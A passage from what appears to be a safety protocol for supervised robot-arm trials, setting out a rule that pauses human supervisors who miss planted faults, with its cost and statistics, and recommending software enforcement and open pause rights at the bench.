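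| Someone changes the gripper, cameras or layout | Stop before the next attempt | The group has checked the limits and run the planted faults again with nobody near the arm |

Pausing after every missed planted danger takes little time. With eight planted dangers a day and a miss rate of 5 per cent, a supervisor would take one 15-minute break every two and a half days. The two-miss rule also separates good supervisors from poor ones fairly well. Someone who misses 5 per cent would break it in about four out of five sets of 60, and someone who misses 1 per cent would break it in about one out of eight.

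Software should enforce the rules that depend on counts, because a supervisor who is losing attention is the least likely to notice it. Anyone at the bench should also be able to pause the run without giving a reason, and a colleague who isn't waiting for the results should decide when it restarts.
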